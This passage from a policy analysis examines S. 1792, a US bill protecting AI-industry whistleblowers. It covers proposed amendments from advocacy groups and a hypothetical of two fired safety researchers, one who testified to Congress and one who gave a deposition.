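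The bill limits the damage a disclosure could do. It does not protect disclosures to the press, and because it covers only lawful acts, it would not excuse someone who revealed classified information. It also gives workers no right to take model weights or source code. Congress could reduce the risk further by naming a secure office to receive technical details, while still protecting a worker who tells a senator in general terms that a weakness exists.

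A dismissed researcher in California might have overlapping claims under S. 1792, section 1102.5 and SB 53, each with its own deadline and procedure. Employers would have to defend the same decision in more than one place. This is a burden, but American employment law already works this way for discrimination and fraud, and S. 1792 does not override state law. The overlap would also be smallest in states that protect only reports of lawbreaking or have no general whistleblower law, which is where workers most need help.

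### What friendly critics would change

Gitau and colleagues, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, support the bill but propose about a dozen amendments. The first would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that the phrase would require a whistleblower to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and would let an employer cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

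This overstates the burden, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief about each. The phrase may even serve a purpose, because all advanced models have some dangerous abilities, and without it a worker could claim protection for reporting a risk that the company was already handling well. But such a report does little harm, and government employees have been free to make similar ones for decades. Deleting the phrase would make the law easier to use and remove much of the vagueness that employers could also complain about.

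They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. As it stands, an engineer who reported that her company had missed New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would have no federal claim unless the incident also involved a federal violation or a danger the company had neglected. Federal judges interpret state law all the time, and the law for government employees covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation". Both facts weaken an objection opponents could raise, that federal judges should not have to interpret a dozen state AI laws.

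Gitau and colleagues' proposal on outside evaluators is harder to assess. It would protect anyone to whom a company gives access under a written agreement. That could include staff at a nonprofit that tests a model under a partnership, who may see that a company has hidden a bad result even though the company does not employ or pay them. But companies might give fewer evaluators access, because ending a partnership could lead to a lawsuit. Congress could limit that effect by protecting evaluators from lawsuits and blacklisting without guaranteeing them continued access.

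Several other proposals concern the price of speaking:

| Gap in S. 1792 | Proposed change | A likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| It does not mention equity | Count equity in double back pay | The bill already allows compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy" |
| It does not mention immigration status | Treat withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation, and allow the worker to stay for up to two years at a time | Immigration changes could cost the bill votes |
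| It acts against NDAs only after someone speaks | Ban contracts that discourage reports, as the SEC does | Companies would have to rewrite many ordinary NDAs |
| Companies pay no fine | Fine a company up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation | The fine could be far larger than the worker's loss |
| It gives workers no head start on proving motive | Presume retaliation within 90 days of a report | A worker who expects dismissal could file a report to gain protection |
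| It does not protect statements to the public | Protect them if official channels fail or the danger is imminent | A public disclosure cannot be taken back |

Equity matters most for senior staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. They note that courts disagree about whether a dismissed worker can recover unvested shares, and that one court recently ruled that stock options are not wages. The bill's general wording might cover unvested shares, but an engineer deciding whether to testify needs to know in advance if it does.

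The visa gap could keep people from speaking up even if the rest of the bill worked. An engineer on an H-1B visa who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Double back pay awarded two years later would come too late to help the engineer meet that deadline.

The critics also ask for quick court orders that let a worker keep their job while the case continues. The bill may already allow something similar, because the aviation procedures let the Labor Department order reinstatement before a case ends, as it can under the consumer product law. But judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce these early orders, so an express power would still help.

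### Two witnesses

Suppose two safety researchers have the same job at OpenAI in Texas. Both know that managers released a model before the safety team had finished testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They reasonably believe that the release was dangerous, but no law required the tests. A Senate committee subpoenas the first researcher, and a family suing the company subpoenas the second for a deposition. Both testify truthfully, and the company fires them.

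| | Senate committee's witness | Private plaintiff's witness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing federal law | No clear protection from dismissal, unless the company's federal contracts bring her under the contractor statutes | The same, plus a possible claim under section 1985(2) if the case is in federal court and managers conspired to punish her |
| S. 1792 | Protects the testimony | Does not protect the deposition |
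| Defence bill amendment, if its wording matches | Protects the testimony | Does not protect the deposition |
| Great American AI Act draft | Protects her only if she reports a violation of federal AI law | The same limit, and a deposition may not count as a report |

S. 1792 would change the result for the Senate's witness, whose testimony describes a specific danger and managers who did not deal with it. The bill would protect her even if the company argued that the hearing was about future legislation and so was not an "investigation", because it separately protects information a worker gives to any committee. She would be less protected if she said only that AI companies were moving too fast, since that describes neither a specific danger nor a particular failure.

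The draft act could also help her, but in a different way. If it became law and OpenAI had promised the tests in its published framework, skipping them would violate federal law. If OpenAI had not promised them, the act would not improve her position.

The family's witness would gain much less. S. 1792 covers testimony in court only in cases brought by the Justice Department or an appropriate agency, so it would probably protect her in a suit by the Federal Trade Commission but not in the family's suit, even if the lawyers asked identical questions. She would be best protected if she had already described the same danger in an email to her manager or a report to an agency or a member of Congress. She could then argue that this earlier report contributed to her dismissal. The company would answer that it dismissed her only for the deposition, which could defeat her claim under this bill.

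None of the changes that Gitau and colleagues propose would close this gap. Congress could close it by extending the testimony clause to any judicial proceeding in which a worker gives evidence about an AI vulnerability or violation, as Sarbanes-Oxley does for fraud. The clause could also cover witnesses before state legislatures and city councils, whom the bill also omits.
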